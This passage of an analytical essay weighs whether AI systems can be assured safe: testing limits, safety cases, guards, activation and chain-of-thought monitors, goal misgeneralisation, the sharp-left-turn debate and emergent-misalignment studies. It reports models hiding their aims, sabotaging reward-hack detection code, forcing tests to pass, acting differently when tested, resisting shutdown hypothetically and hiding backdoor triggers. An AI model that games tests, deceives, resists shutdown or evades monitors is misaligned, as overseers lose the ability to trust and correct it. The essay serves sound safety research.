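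Tests also have to include each type of situation in proportion to how often it occurs in practice, as Bishop and Povyakalo (2017) explain in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*. If those proportions change, engineers can sometimes adjust the result. Bishop (2002), in *Rescaling Reliability Bounds for a New Operational Profile*, does this for conventional programs by measuring how often each part of the code runs under the new pattern of use. This is much harder with a neural network, which has no separate piece of code for each type of situation.

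A system may also pass all its tests because the tests are flawed. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that the procedure for generating tests may systematically miss the inputs that make a system fail. Passing more tests from the same procedure can't rule this out, so an assessor needs another kind of evidence.

Nobody would know the untested share (the first column of the table) for a general learner, because that share depends on jobs that people have not yet thought of giving the learner.

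### Learning from a limited release

Testers could avoid much of this difficulty by drawing their tests at random from real use. If 5% of real situations were of the neglected kind, 3,000 random ones would include about 150 of them. A cautious release similarly exposes a model to real use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that when some of the company's staff used a model trained to work alone on long tasks, they saw unwanted behaviour that the evaluations before release had missed. OpenAI suspended access, built new tests from the failures, improved the model and its safeguards, and then restored limited access. It concluded that "No fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior".

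This supports premise 2, and it comes from a developer with a commercial interest in having people trust its tests. It also counts against a strong reading of premise 3. Trial and error revealed the faults, and OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only minor ones. The company tested them on a small set of cases where the model had already misbehaved, so the result is weaker evidence about new types of failure.

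Byrnes doubts that gradual release will be enough for AGI. In *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* (2026), he compares it to addressing the fear that a large nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere by first testing a weapon a tenth of the size, then one a fifth of the size. The smaller tests give little information about what the large weapon will do. The analogy fits only failures that give no warning on a small scale. OpenAI's long-task model did give warnings, but a system that waited for a chance to gain lasting power might not.

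### Aircraft, cars and medicines

An engineer could object that none of this is new. Aircraft fly through weather that nobody has listed, and testing alone could not show that they meet their safety targets. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) gives the example of a target of less than one critical failure in a billion hours. By the arithmetic above, showing this with 95% confidence would take three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years.

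Engineers make up the difference by understanding the system and its surroundings. Bloomfield and Rushby, who have spent decades assuring critical systems and describe themselves as outsiders to AI, set out the traditional process. Engineers describe the environment and what the system must do in it, then look for circumstances that could lead to harm. They write safety requirements for these hazards and check that every hazard is covered. They then specify how the system will work, build it, verify that it meets the requirements, and assemble the full argument for whoever has to approve it.

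Nuclear engineers don't need to list every event, because they choose worst cases, such as the largest credible tsunami, that stand in for all the milder ones. A wall that can withstand that wave will also withstand smaller ones that nobody has described. This is a better account of reactor safety than Bostrom and Yudkowsky's, and it weakens the argument that nobody can test for situations that nobody can list. However, the method requires engineers to know which dimensions matter and what the worst credible case is on each. Bloomfield and Rushby think that may be difficult for AI, and it is hard to say what the equivalent of the largest credible tsunami would be for a system that can do office work.

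Aircraft accidents show how much safety depends on foreseeing hazards. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, no modern aircraft has crashed because engineers failed to verify the software against its safety requirements; the requirements themselves were at fault. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes, for example, the engineers had not dealt with the hazard of a fault in a single sensor. Systems built on large general-purpose models make it harder both to set the right requirements and to verify that the system meets them. Developers often don't know where people will use these systems, so they can't examine a particular environment for hazards. They also don't understand in detail how the trained network works, so they have to rely on methods such as random testing, which Bloomfield and Rushby say give very low confidence.

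Driverless cars seem closer to a general learner because their surroundings are so varied. Developers therefore restrict them to certain roads, speeds and weather. Bishop and colleagues note that assessment is easier still for a self-moving crane in a factory or a heavy truck in an open mine. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* also describes a statistical method in which fairly high prior confidence, based on what developers already know about the car, could reduce the testing required to a feasible amount. Even when a car meets something nobody listed, such as a mattress on a motorway, engineers can say that it should avoid the mattress or stop.

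Byrnes thinks that with AGI, engineers would have neither a list of the situations the system will face nor a list of the correct responses. His example is an AI system told to do what Jeff Bezos did and build a hugely valuable company. In 1994 nobody could have written instructions for running a modern cloud computing business, because Bezos and his employees had not yet invented the idea. The system would be valuable because it worked out things that nobody could tell it to do.

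Byrnes worked at an engineering research firm from 2015 to 2021, though he doesn't claim to be an expert in high-reliability engineering. His colleagues there built an instrument for the Parker Solar Probe, a spacecraft that flies through the Sun's outer atmosphere. They couldn't test it there first, so in the table's terms the untested share was 100%, but it worked. The team was confident because they had detailed models of how each part would behave and had compared them with measurements from heat, vibration and radiation tests. Byrnes wants the same kind of understanding for AGI, though probably of its motives rather than its individual actions, and he says nobody knows how to get it.

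Medicines are a harder case for him. Regulators approve some drugs based on trials in a sample of patients, even though nobody fully understands how the drugs work. They can do this because future patients will have much the same bodies as current ones, and because the approval specifies a condition and a dose. Doctors also keep reporting side effects after approval. Deep understanding is therefore not always necessary when the population is stable and easy to sample. A general learner moving from job to job would have no such population, though a version approved for one job might.

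### Why a driving test can be short

Society also trusts people without testing them exhaustively. A driving test covers a few local roads, and the new driver is then allowed to drive across a continent. If an examiner can license a person after less than an hour, it seems unreasonable to demand much more of an AI system.

The test can be short because the examiner already knows a lot about people. The examiner checks steering and observation but assumes that the candidate doesn't want to hit pedestrians. MIRI argues that people can teach one another norms such as "don't deceive" because human brains share a complicated background that nobody has to spell out. A machine without this background could pass the same test for other reasons. Licensing people therefore supports premise 3, since it relies on an assumption about aims that holds for most candidates.

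MIRI made this argument in 2014, before developers trained large models on enormous amounts of human writing. Such models may have picked up some of the missing background, but that would need separate evidence. Testers can also run thousands of copies of a model through the same dangerous situation, which they can't do with a person. But a fault in one copy will usually be in all of them, so they could all make the same mistake on the same day, which a million human drivers don't do.

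### Limits that work whatever the system aims at

Deep Blue was harmless because its abilities were limited, and engineers also limit what more dangerous machines can do. Bloomfield and Rushby call the device that enforces such a limit a guard. It is a simple, thoroughly checked mechanism that monitors a complicated system and intervenes if the system leaves a safe region. A guard on a reactor needs only a few measurements, such as temperature, pressure and flow, and no detailed model of the core. Guards are most useful where checking a result is easier than producing it.

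Claude's proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that unpredictable actions can lead to predictable results. Nobody could have predicted Claude's steps, and nobody had to establish what it was aiming at, because the Lean checker accepts only valid steps. This works because mathematics has an exact definition of a valid step, while there is no exact definition of a harmless business decision.

The engineer Anton Troynikov, in reply to Byrnes, suggests limits that would apply in any field. Developers could limit the computing power and electricity that a system uses, since these are easy to measure even if its plans are not. This would restrict how much a system could do in a given time, but it would be less useful against a single bad action, such as a ruinous bank transfer, which takes almost no electricity.

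A commenter on Byrnes's post recommends listing unwanted outcomes and the conditions that make them possible. If lightning would destroy a machine, for instance, its designers should keep it indoors during thunderstorms. Byrnes considers a similar proposal, that engineers need only specify what a system must not do, such as break the law, and answers that nobody knows how to make a system reliably obey the law either. Both are right about their own examples. A sensor can detect a thunderstorm, but deciding whether a contract is fraudulent takes much of the judgement that the rule was supposed to make unnecessary.

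Another commenter suggests having many AI systems check one another, as fallible people do in organisations. Suppose each system makes a dangerous choice in 1 case in 1,000. If their mistakes are independent, two systems will both make one in only 1 case in a million. But copies with the same fault will go wrong in the same cases, so the second adds nothing. Bloomfield and Rushby say that using independently developed systems almost certainly improves reliability, but that it is very hard to show by how much.

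Limits also reduce what a system can be used for. An employer who wants an AI system to run a warehouse must let it order stock and direct staff, and each permission gives it another way to do harm. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that two leaders of OpenAI, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, have proposed a much broader restriction. They want shared standards to limit how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, with the limits rising as safety techniques improve. They argue that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand. If they are right, good aims would not be enough for safety, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second conclusion would be incomplete.

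### How far anyone can check a system's aims

To check a system's aims, people need a description of what those aims should be. OpenAI and Anthropic both publish long documents about how their models should behave. A commenter on Byrnes's post says that writing such specifications is a large part of safety work on current systems. Staff decide, for example, how a model should respond when someone asks for medical advice or for help with a bioweapon, and the documents grow as models become more capable. In 2022, Joshua Achiam of OpenAI called for hundreds of pages of such specifications, with acceptable error rates for each area of use.

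Byrnes regards such work as a waste of time for AGI. If a system follows only the letter of the rules, he argues, it will find loopholes however long the list is. If it reliably follows their spirit, the single rule "Don't do bad things" would be enough. The second claim goes too far, because a well-meaning new employee can still misjudge what an employer wants and benefit from a handbook. Byrnes is more convincing when he says that the document doesn't make a system follow it. Developers need separate evidence that a model has the character they have described.

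Some of this evidence comes from how models behave. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes a Wall Street Journal report on OpenAI's decision in September 2026 not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on alignment tests. It was not always honest about its actions, and it sometimes went ahead with a task without asking permission. Ordinary tests can therefore show before release that a model doesn't behave as its developers intended, at least when somebody has thought to test for the problem.

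Such tests are less informative if a model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested. OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6.2 Astra, which Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, reports more signs that the model recognises tests, and some results in which its stated reasoning was a less reliable check. In the worst case, no test would resemble real use in the respect that matters, so the untested share would be 100%.

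Interpretability research tries to get around this by using a network's internal activity to work out what it is computing. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes one practical use. Programs called classifiers examine the network's activity each time it produces a token, which is a word or piece of a word. They pass possible problems to automated investigators, which examine the model's actions and whatever reasoning is available. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the model.

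This falls short of reading a system's aims. A classifier recognises patterns like those in its training data, so distribution shift can affect it too. An aim that nobody has thought to look for could go unnoticed.

A model's stated reasoning is easier to interpret because it is in ordinary language. Many current models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before they answer or act. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) gives the example of a model that writes that it intends to cheat, which is easier to monitor than one that leaves this out. But the written steps may not include everything that influenced the answer. OpenAI has also found that monitoring gets harder as models become more capable, so this check may be weakest for the systems that most need it. InfoCom reports that OpenAI wants the first of its proposed capability thresholds to focus on this problem.

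Developers have begun to combine these sources of evidence in safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. This definition is awkward to apply to a general learner, which has no single context.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says developers should need structured safety documents to continue training their most advanced models by reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, these documents would be full safety cases. OpenAI calls that standard an "aspirational north star" and admits that matching the rigor of aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI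 plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that the guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. They apply only to reinforcement learning, not to the use of a finished model inside or outside the company.

An outside assessment that began in November shows what the evidence about aims might look like. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, lists the four claims that the team will examine:

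- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Strong tests do not produce such subversion.
- Models have not attempted it during use inside the company.
- The reasoning behind any attempt would be detectable.

None of these four claims describes a model's aims directly. The team will infer those aims from the model's training, its past behaviour and a judgement about whether monitors would have noticed anything worse. This is reasonable evidence about a model in OpenAI's own offices. Applying it to unfamiliar work elsewhere requires assuming that the same aims will guide the model there, which the four claims would not establish.

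Besides such evidence, OpenAI relies heavily on restricting what its models can reach during research because, as it wrote in November, it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm". It also thinks developers should train their most advanced models without live internet access. Premise 3 is therefore too strong for a model in a sealed laboratory, where limits provide much of the assurance. But OpenAI also says alignment becomes more important as models gain wider access. An employer who could assign a system to any job would have removed most of the limits, and would need to know much more about the system's aims than anyone can now check.

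## Whether a system's aims hold as it learns more

A check of a system's aims on its first day at work happens before it has learned the job, and Premise 4 is that those aims may not hold as it learns. They could change, or they could stay the same but lead to different behaviour once the system has more options. Suppose an AI system running a warehouse aims to keep recorded complaints low, while its owner wants satisfied customers. As long as the only way to reduce complaints is to send the right goods on time, nobody can tell the two aims apart. Once the system works out that it can hide the complaints form, the two aims lead to different actions, even though the system's aim hasn't changed.

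### Correcting beliefs and correcting aims

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of MIRI, made the best-known argument for this premise in 2022. It extends Steinhardt's point that the world corrects mistaken beliefs more readily than mistaken values. Byrnes's *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* quotes the main passage, from Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities*. Yudkowsky argues that there is roughly one right answer to what the world is like, and that training corrects a system that gets it wrong because its predictions fail. There is no such single answer about what to aim for. Many different aims produce good behaviour in the cases that trainers score, and the world provides no feedback against those that would produce bad behaviour elsewhere. He concludes that when a system's abilities extend far beyond its training, its alignment will not extend as far.

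*Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well*, an essay written at the AI company Goodfire, describes a model that wrongly learns from its training data that calculations with logarithms nearly always give an answer starting with 2. When its simulation of a suspension bridge in a storm goes wrong, the model traces the error to this habit and stops trusting it. The same model might also learn to be nice, but to make people psychologically dependent on it because this scored slightly better with the people rating its answers. If it notices this tendency, no calculation fails whichever way it responds, and what it does next depends on what it already wants. It might drop the dependence, drop the niceness, or combine the two into a new trait.

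The essay adds that a model can easily gain ability by accident. If engineers meant to train a model on weather records but mistakenly gave it Spanish Wikipedia, the model would still end up knowing more. A similar mistake in data meant to teach sincerity could teach flattery instead.

In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Soares describes how he expects some trained aims to fail as a system becomes more capable. He imagines a company called OpenMind that trains its systems in video games and simulations. The company trains them to let certain characters remove them from a game and not to strip-mine in Minecraft, and it gets good answers from them to moral questions. Then one system becomes able to master subjects far outside its training. It still takes bad news into account, because ignoring it would make its plans worse. But it no longer lets people switch it off, because its better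 reasoning makes it clearer that it couldn't finish anything afterwards. Soares calls this moment the "sharp left turn". He doesn't think a system would have to redesign itself to reach it, since humans overtook chimpanzees without being able to rewire their own brains.

Even if nature doesn't correct a wrong aim, a right aim won't necessarily go wrong. Soares gives a reason to think it would, claiming that better reasoning works against limits such as accepting shutdown. That is plausible for rules that obstruct the system's other aims, but less clear for an aim such as satisfying customers, which better reasoning would help the system achieve. People can also correct wrong aims by complaining about a system or retraining it. The Goodfire essay accepts this but warns about what happens if that supervision ends or the system gets around it.

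Soares acknowledges that his view is hard to test. He would not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he admits that sceptics may stay sceptical until it is too late, because most of the early evidence he expected has already come in. He could change his mind if he gained a technical understanding of intelligence or saw systems pass certain thresholds of ability without a break. He doesn't say which thresholds, so the rapid progress of 2025 and 2026 can't settle the question. He doubts that the problem is very different in kind from others that science has solved, but he thinks it is harder because people will probably have to master it before they have had much time to work with general systems.

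### Agents that ignored the coin

A small experiment shows that an agent can stay skilled in a new setting without pursuing the intended aim. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Lauro Langosco, Jack Koch and colleagues trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character jumps over obstacles and dodges monsters to reach a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The researchers then moved the coin to random places. The agents still handled the obstacles well, but they often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

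This is goal misgeneralisation, in which a system stays competent in new situations but pursues an aim other than the intended one. Another game in the same paper rewarded agents for opening chests, and each chest used up one key. Keys were scarce in training, so it always made sense to pick them up. When the researchers made keys plentiful and chests scarce, the agents kept collecting keys they didn't need.

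The CoinRun agents missed the coin much less often when the researchers placed it randomly in even a few per cent of the training levels. But this simple remedy requires someone to realise that the coin's position matters, and such details are hard to identify in situations nobody has anticipated. The agents were also small networks trained only on their game, and "run right" may be closer to a habit than an aim. The experiment shows that training can leave a system's aim undetermined, but it provides little evidence of how often this happens in a system trained on a large part of what people have written about what they want.

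### The story of Ev

In CoinRun, researchers changed the agent's situation by moving the coin. A general learner can similarly change its own situation, since each discovery gives it actions that its trainers never saw it choose between. Byrnes calls this a self-generated distribution shift, as opposed to an external one, such as a colder climate. A system with all three ingredients of open-ended learning would keep causing such shifts for as long as it kept learning.

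Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate the danger with human evolution. Natural selection favoured ancestors who passed on more of their genes, but when their descendants became clever enough to understand this, they invented condoms rather than adopting the spread of their genes as a goal. Byrnes thinks the general point is sound but that evolution is a poor model of how people build AI. In his comparison, the genome corresponds to the program code, and a person's lifetime of learning corresponds to the training run. Evolution corresponds at most to an automated search for a few good settings. He wanted a story in which someone designs the learner deliberately, as programmers do.

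He therefore imagines Ev, a minor deity who designs human beings 100,000 years ago. She wants them to have high inclusive genetic fitness, which roughly means leaving as many copies of their genes as possible, through their own children and those of their relatives. She gives them a brain that can learn and innate drives to guide the learning. Injuries hurt, so people avoid them, and sugar tastes good, so people seek it. She tests the design on groups of people in Africa, makes some adjustments, and leaves until 2025.

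People still have the drives Ev gave them. They like sweet food and sex, and dislike pain. But they also eat ice cream and explore imaginary landscapes in video games without leaving the house. Some take Ozempic because they don't like the appetite Ev gave them, and others use contraceptives. Ev never managed to make people want genetic fitness itself. If they wanted it now, men would be bidding their life savings for the chance to be sperm donors. This hardly mattered in Ev's test environment, because people who followed their drives there left about as many descendants as they could.

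Byrnes sees a pattern in these surprises. Over the centuries, human inventions have tended to satisfy innate drives more and more directly, much as a system does when it games its score. Whole cultures show this tendency, but individuals can resist it. Most people, for example, don't want to take cocaine, however strongly it would act on the brain's reward system.

The story has an advantage over the evolutionary version because human brains changed very little in the period it covers, while people themselves changed the range of things they could do. It also distinguishes whether an outcome is surprising from whether it is disastrous. Byrnes claims only that Ev would not have predicted the modern world. Nobody can say whether she would be pleased with it, because she is fictional and Byrnes leaves her deeper wishes open.

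One objection is that Ev was careless and a better designer would have foreseen ice cream. Byrnes hopes that AI developers will do better, but he notes that the surprises look obvious only in hindsight, and he thinks some researchers already propose drives with plainly dangerous consequences. Another objection is that Ev was away for thousands of generations, and no employer would leave a system alone for that long. A system that thinks much faster than people could discover a lot in a month, but the story doesn't show how much. Because the story draws on a single species, it can show that a learner's behaviour may move far from what its designer expected, but not how likely that is.

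### Pope's argument that evolution is no evidence

Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues that the human leap in ability has a specific cause that AI development lacks. In most animals, almost everything an individual learns is lost when it dies, and only small genetic changes pass to the next generation. Humans also pass on what they learn through culture. Pope estimates that a brain making two adjustments a second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if people pass on only one ten-thousandth of what they learn, culture still accumulates knowledge roughly 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

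AI developers put most of their computing power into one large training run and keep the result, rather than training billions of learners and deleting each one before taking a single step forward. They therefore have no comparable waste to eliminate. To repeat the human leap, Pope says, a developer would have to build a learner inside the main training process, give it about a billion times as much computation as the process around it, and leave it unsupervised. He compares drawing lessons from evolution to drawing lessons from a car company whose cars exploded because it used landmines as hubcaps.

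Mowshowitz, in *Response to Quintin Pope’s Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), objects that a record of exploding cars would still be useful information about car companies. He argues that if humans had gained their abilities slowly over millions of years and had consciously pursued genetic fitness, everyone would have found that reassuring, so the opposite result must also be evidence. Pope replies that it is not evidence if culture would have produced the rapid gain in abilities anyway.

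Probability theory shows exactly where they differ. Let p be the probability, before looking at human history, that some general feature of learning systems causes such breaks, and suppose that this feature would certainly have caused the human one. Let q be the probability that humans would have had their break without any such feature. After taking the human case into account, the probability of the general feature is:

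p / (p + (1 − p) × q)

If p is 20% and q is 1, the answer is still 20%, which is Pope's position. The answer rises to 33% if q is 0.5 and to 96% if q is 0.01. Mowshowitz only needs q to be less than 1 for human history to be some evidence. Pope has a good explanation for the speed of the human leap, so q is probably high, but it is hard to be certain of any explanation of a single prehistoric event.

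Pope also argues that ancient and modern people are, in machine learning terms, two training runs on different data, so it isn't surprising that they behave differently. A person born today grew up with ice cream and television, rather than learning to live in ancient Africa and then moving to a city. In CoinRun, by contrast, the same trained agent was put in a changed environment. Mowshowitz doesn't find Pope's argument reassuring, because it implies that a system's aims depend heavily on the details of its training, which developers keep changing.

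Pope also expects the methods that make models behave well to keep working as models become more capable. He lists eight such methods, including reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's ratings of a model's answers guide its training. He compares them with eleven recent technical advances and expects no serious conflict in any of the 88 possible pairs. He makes an exception for methods that rely on the details of a network's internal structure. He recommends testing pairs chosen at random. Mowshowitz accepts the comparison as weak evidence, but points out that the models involved all had similar levels of ability, whereas the dispute is about much more capable ones.

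Pope worries most about the case closest to premise 4, a system that keeps refining its own training data. He thinks this is riskier than a system that helps design better networks, because a model's values come mainly from its data. He considers the risk manageable, since training a model to act in a certain way mostly makes it act similarly in similar circumstances. He is less sure of the longer-term effects when each model learns from the previous model's output.

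These arguments weaken the evolutionary comparison more than the story of Ev. Pope has rejected attempts to defend the comparison by substituting programmers for evolution, arguing that the causes at work are still too different. However, the story requires only one of those causes, that a learner's discoveries widen its choices, and this doesn't depend on how inefficient evolution was.

### Knowing what people want

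In *Alignment likely generalizes further than capabilities* (2024), Beren Millidge argues the reverse of Yudkowsky and Soares's claim. Byrnes summarizes this view, which Pope shares, as saying that it is usually much easier to know what one wants than how to get it. For example, Byrnes has no idea how to make a super-plague, but he is firmly against making one. On this view, if developers can give a system preferences at all, those preferences can cover things nobody yet knows how to do. A system that is unsure can ask someone or choose the cautious option.

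A commenter on Byrnes's post adds that AI systems get far more detailed guidance than Ev gave people. Ev installed a few crude drives, while language models learn from millions of personal stories, court judgments and philosophy books, many of which describe how people felt about what others did to them.

Millidge's argument answers the worry that a system won't understand human wishes in new situations. The warehouse system could work out from its reading that customers would object to a hidden complaints form. But a confidence trickster also understands what people want well. The argument works if training attached the system's aim to its concept of what people want, because the aim then applies wherever the concept does. If training attached the aim to something that only coincided with good behaviour, such as high ratings, a better understanding of people will help the system get high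 ratings.

### Whether humans really abandoned evolution's aim

Other critics dispute that humans are a failure of alignment. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)*, Jacob Cannell (2023) puts humans' evolutionary success at more than 10,000 times what one would expect of a typical great ape species. On this view, the use of condoms matters little when the species is doing so well. He adds that if intelligence regularly broke the link between behaviour and reproduction, there ought to be ruins left by earlier intelligent species that lost interest in having young, and he knows of none. Some people also deliberately pursue something like genetic fitness, as noble families did when they worried about bloodlines.

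A commenter replied that selection favours genes that become more common relative to their rivals, not large populations. A gene that gives its carriers slightly more offspring, but with each copy slightly reduces the number every member of the species has, will spread even if the species shrinks or dies out. By this measure, people who could have more children and choose not to act against what selection favours. Cannell answered that the exact measure doesn't matter, because humans haven't failed on any reasonable one.

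In *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024), Katja Grace also finds humans "weirdly aligned with natural selection". One reader objected that this is true only for a very broad sense of natural selection. Applied to AI, alignment in that sense would support the prediction that AI systems will be good at surviving, but not that they will do what their developers tried to train them to do.

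That objection seems right. Cannell and Grace give good reasons to doubt that a learner's original aims must disappear completely. But developers want much more from a system than survival. The warehouse owner would not be satisfied with a system that still existed in large numbers but sent out only some of the orders.

### How closely people supervise

Byrnes considers three reasons for optimism about a system that keeps making discoveries, and is not fully convinced by any of them.

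The first argument is that people will take part in the discoveries. If a person and an AI system find a new option together, the person can say at once whether they want to use it. Byrnes agrees that people use current models this way, but he thinks it works because the models still need people to judge ideas and build on them, and that future systems won't. He also considers plans to have AI solve alignment circular. Tools that make researchers 50% more productive could still rely on people in this way, but a tenfold gain would need the kind of independent system whose alignment is in question.

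A system's good motives might survive independent work. A system that wants to solve a protein-design problem would use its inventiveness on proteins rather than on finding new ways to satisfy whatever internal drives it has. Byrnes asks how anyone would ensure this. Soares has argued that open-ended discovery requires a system to think about its own thinking, which leads it to reconsider its aims. Byrnes isn't sure he agrees, and calls this step "neither fine-by-default nor doomed". He also worries that a system which only solves the problems people set it would not protect them from their own bad decisions. For example, governments fund research on dangerous viruses, even though he thinks the risk of a leak far outweighs the benefits.

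The remaining reason is that developers have better tools than Ev. They can examine a network's internal activity, and might be able to give it an explicit aim, whereas Ev relied on drives that only correlated with her own aim. Byrnes thinks such plans might work but leans towards pessimism, because an aim fixed in advance would have to stay suitable through repeated changes in how the system understands the world, which has no precedent. He also mentions that developers could avoid the problem by giving AI systems social and moral drives like those of people and accepting whatever the systems come to value, much as parents leave the future to their children.

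Much of the disagreement is about supervision. Byrnes doubts that testing before release can give high confidence in a system's values, because they could shift over a long period of discovery, as a person's do over decades. He takes supervision during use more seriously, because Ev did not supervise at all. Pope and Millidge have in mind systems that developers keep checking and correcting, while Yudkowsky and Soares have in mind a system that such checks can no longer control.

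How far each picture applies depends partly on how fast a system produces new options. Suppose a warehouse manager needs an hour to understand each change an AI system proposes. If it proposes 20 a week, she can check all of them in half her working time. If it proposes 2,000, she can check only 2% in a 40-hour week. She could check the 40 most important, but she might need the system's help to identify them. An employer can keep the number down by making the system wait for approval, but would then lose much of what it could have contributed.

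### Narrow training with wide effects

Byrnes's second reason for optimism, that good motives might persist, depends on how firmly training fixes a system's motives. Experiments on language models have given some surprising results. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a smaller set of examples. In each of the 6,000 examples, a user asked for help with code and the assistant supplied code with security flaws, without mentioning the flaws.

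The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to code. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. For instance, it said that AI should enslave humans, and it gave dangerous advice. On a wider set of questions, the rate was about 6%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment because the broad change appeared without training on broadly bad behaviour.

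Models trained on secure code didn't change in this way, and neither did models trained on the same flawed code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class. The flawed code alone was therefore not enough to cause the change. The change seems to depend on what the examples imply about the assistant, since giving flawed code to a student who needs it is helpful and slipping it to someone who trusts you isn't. In another version of the experiment, the model learned to write flawed code only when a particular phrase appeared in the prompt. It then gave misaligned answers only when that phrase was present, so testers who didn't know the phrase would have found nothing wrong.

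Other groups soon got similar results. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues trained models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. The models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with only half a billion weights. The effect counts against Pope's rule of thumb that training mostly affects behaviour in similar circumstances, since a question about how to rule the world isn't much like a request for code.

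In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers at OpenAI looked for the cause inside the network. They found a pattern of activity linked to morally dubious characters in the model's training text. Strengthening the pattern made answers worse, and weakening it made them better. Fine-tuning on a few hundred good examples largely restored the model's earlier behaviour. In an article accompanying an interview with Betley's co-author Owain Evans, Qureshi describes related work on persona vectors. Researchers compare a model's activity on examples with and without a trait, such as sycophancy, and can then strengthen or weaken that trait. Qureshi notes that this gives control over the behaviour without explaining everything the model represents by an idea such as "evil".

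Turner, Soligo and colleagues offer a further explanation in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy* (2025). They got a model to give bad medical advice while otherwise behaving normally, but only by penalising it for changing its behaviour elsewhere. Without the penalty, training favoured a general change in behaviour, which fitted the examples more efficiently. Giving bad advice in general is apparently simpler for the network to learn than giving bad advice only about medicine.

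These findings partly support both sides. They show that a small amount of training can undo good behaviour well beyond the subject of that training, so a general learner that picked up one bad practice at work might change in other ways too. But Yudkowsky and Soares describe aims as almost unconstrained, whereas these models seem to have moved between recognisable human types and to be easy to return to the better one. Those types probably come from human writing, so they may be a weaker guide to systems that learn mostly from their own trial and error. *Some reasons alignment doesn’t generalise well* expects trainers to find the aims of such systems hardest to predict.

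### Reward hacking that spread

Betley and colleagues chose their bad examples deliberately. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid, Benjamin Wright and colleagues at Anthropic tested whether a model could reach a similar state through ordinary training. They started with a model that had not yet had safety training and gave it documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests. One trick was to make a program exit early with a signal that all tests had passed. They then trained the model by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because they allowed cheating.

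In one study, a model learned to cheat, and at about the same point its scores worsened on tests of other misbehaviour. It did two things that nobody had trained it to do. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work in 12% of cases. When they asked it simple questions about its goals, about half of its answers included reasoning about hiding its real aims.

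Standard safety training on conversations then made the model behave well in conversations, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it acted as an agent. This is direct evidence for the worry about Ev's test environment, because the model looked fine in the situations the corrective training covered but not in some others.

Another remedy took less effort and worked better. The researchers told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting. It still cheated on nearly every task, but the spread to other misbehaviour fell by 75–90%. The result fits Betley's security-class experiment, where permission also removed the wider effect. It suggests that developers can influence what a model learns about itself from an act, even when they can't prevent it.

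The experiment comes closer to a learner that goes beyond its training than the fine-tuning studies do, because the model practised cheating through its own attempts. But the researchers supplied the idea of cheating in the documents and picked tasks where it would work. Neither this experiment nor the others tested whether a model would revise its aims after discovering a new kind of action. A closer test would let a system build up discoveries over a long period without correction, then compare its choices at the end with those at the start.

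### Good behaviour that spread

If bad behaviour can spread from a narrow source, good behaviour might too. Cameron Tice, Puria Radmard and colleagues tested a version of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) by training language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on different mixes of text. Adding documents about well-behaved AI cut the rate of misaligned responses from 45% to 9%, while adding documents about misaligned AI increased it. Later training to make the models useful assistants weakened both effects but didn't remove them.

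This supports Millidge's side more directly than anything in the debate about evolution. The models had only read about good conduct, yet this changed what they chose. Encouragingly, the effect also lasted through further training, which could easily have erased it. However, the models were small by current standards and were tested on written scenarios. A description of a well-behaved AI system can also only cover temptations that its author has thought of. If Ev's humans went wrong, it was over things like ice cream, which didn't exist when she wrote the instructions.

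## Systems that keep learning after release

In the experiments on narrow training, researchers decided when a model would change and could examine it before anyone used it. A system that learns after release changes while people rely on it, and it learns from experiences its developer didn't choose. If a system's aims can shift as it learns, as premise 4 holds, a shift would be hardest to catch in a system of this kind.

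Most current systems don't have continual learning in any strong form. As *What are the real problems of continual learning?* points out, a language model doesn't remember an earlier conversation unless it has written notes for itself.

### Three levels of continual learning

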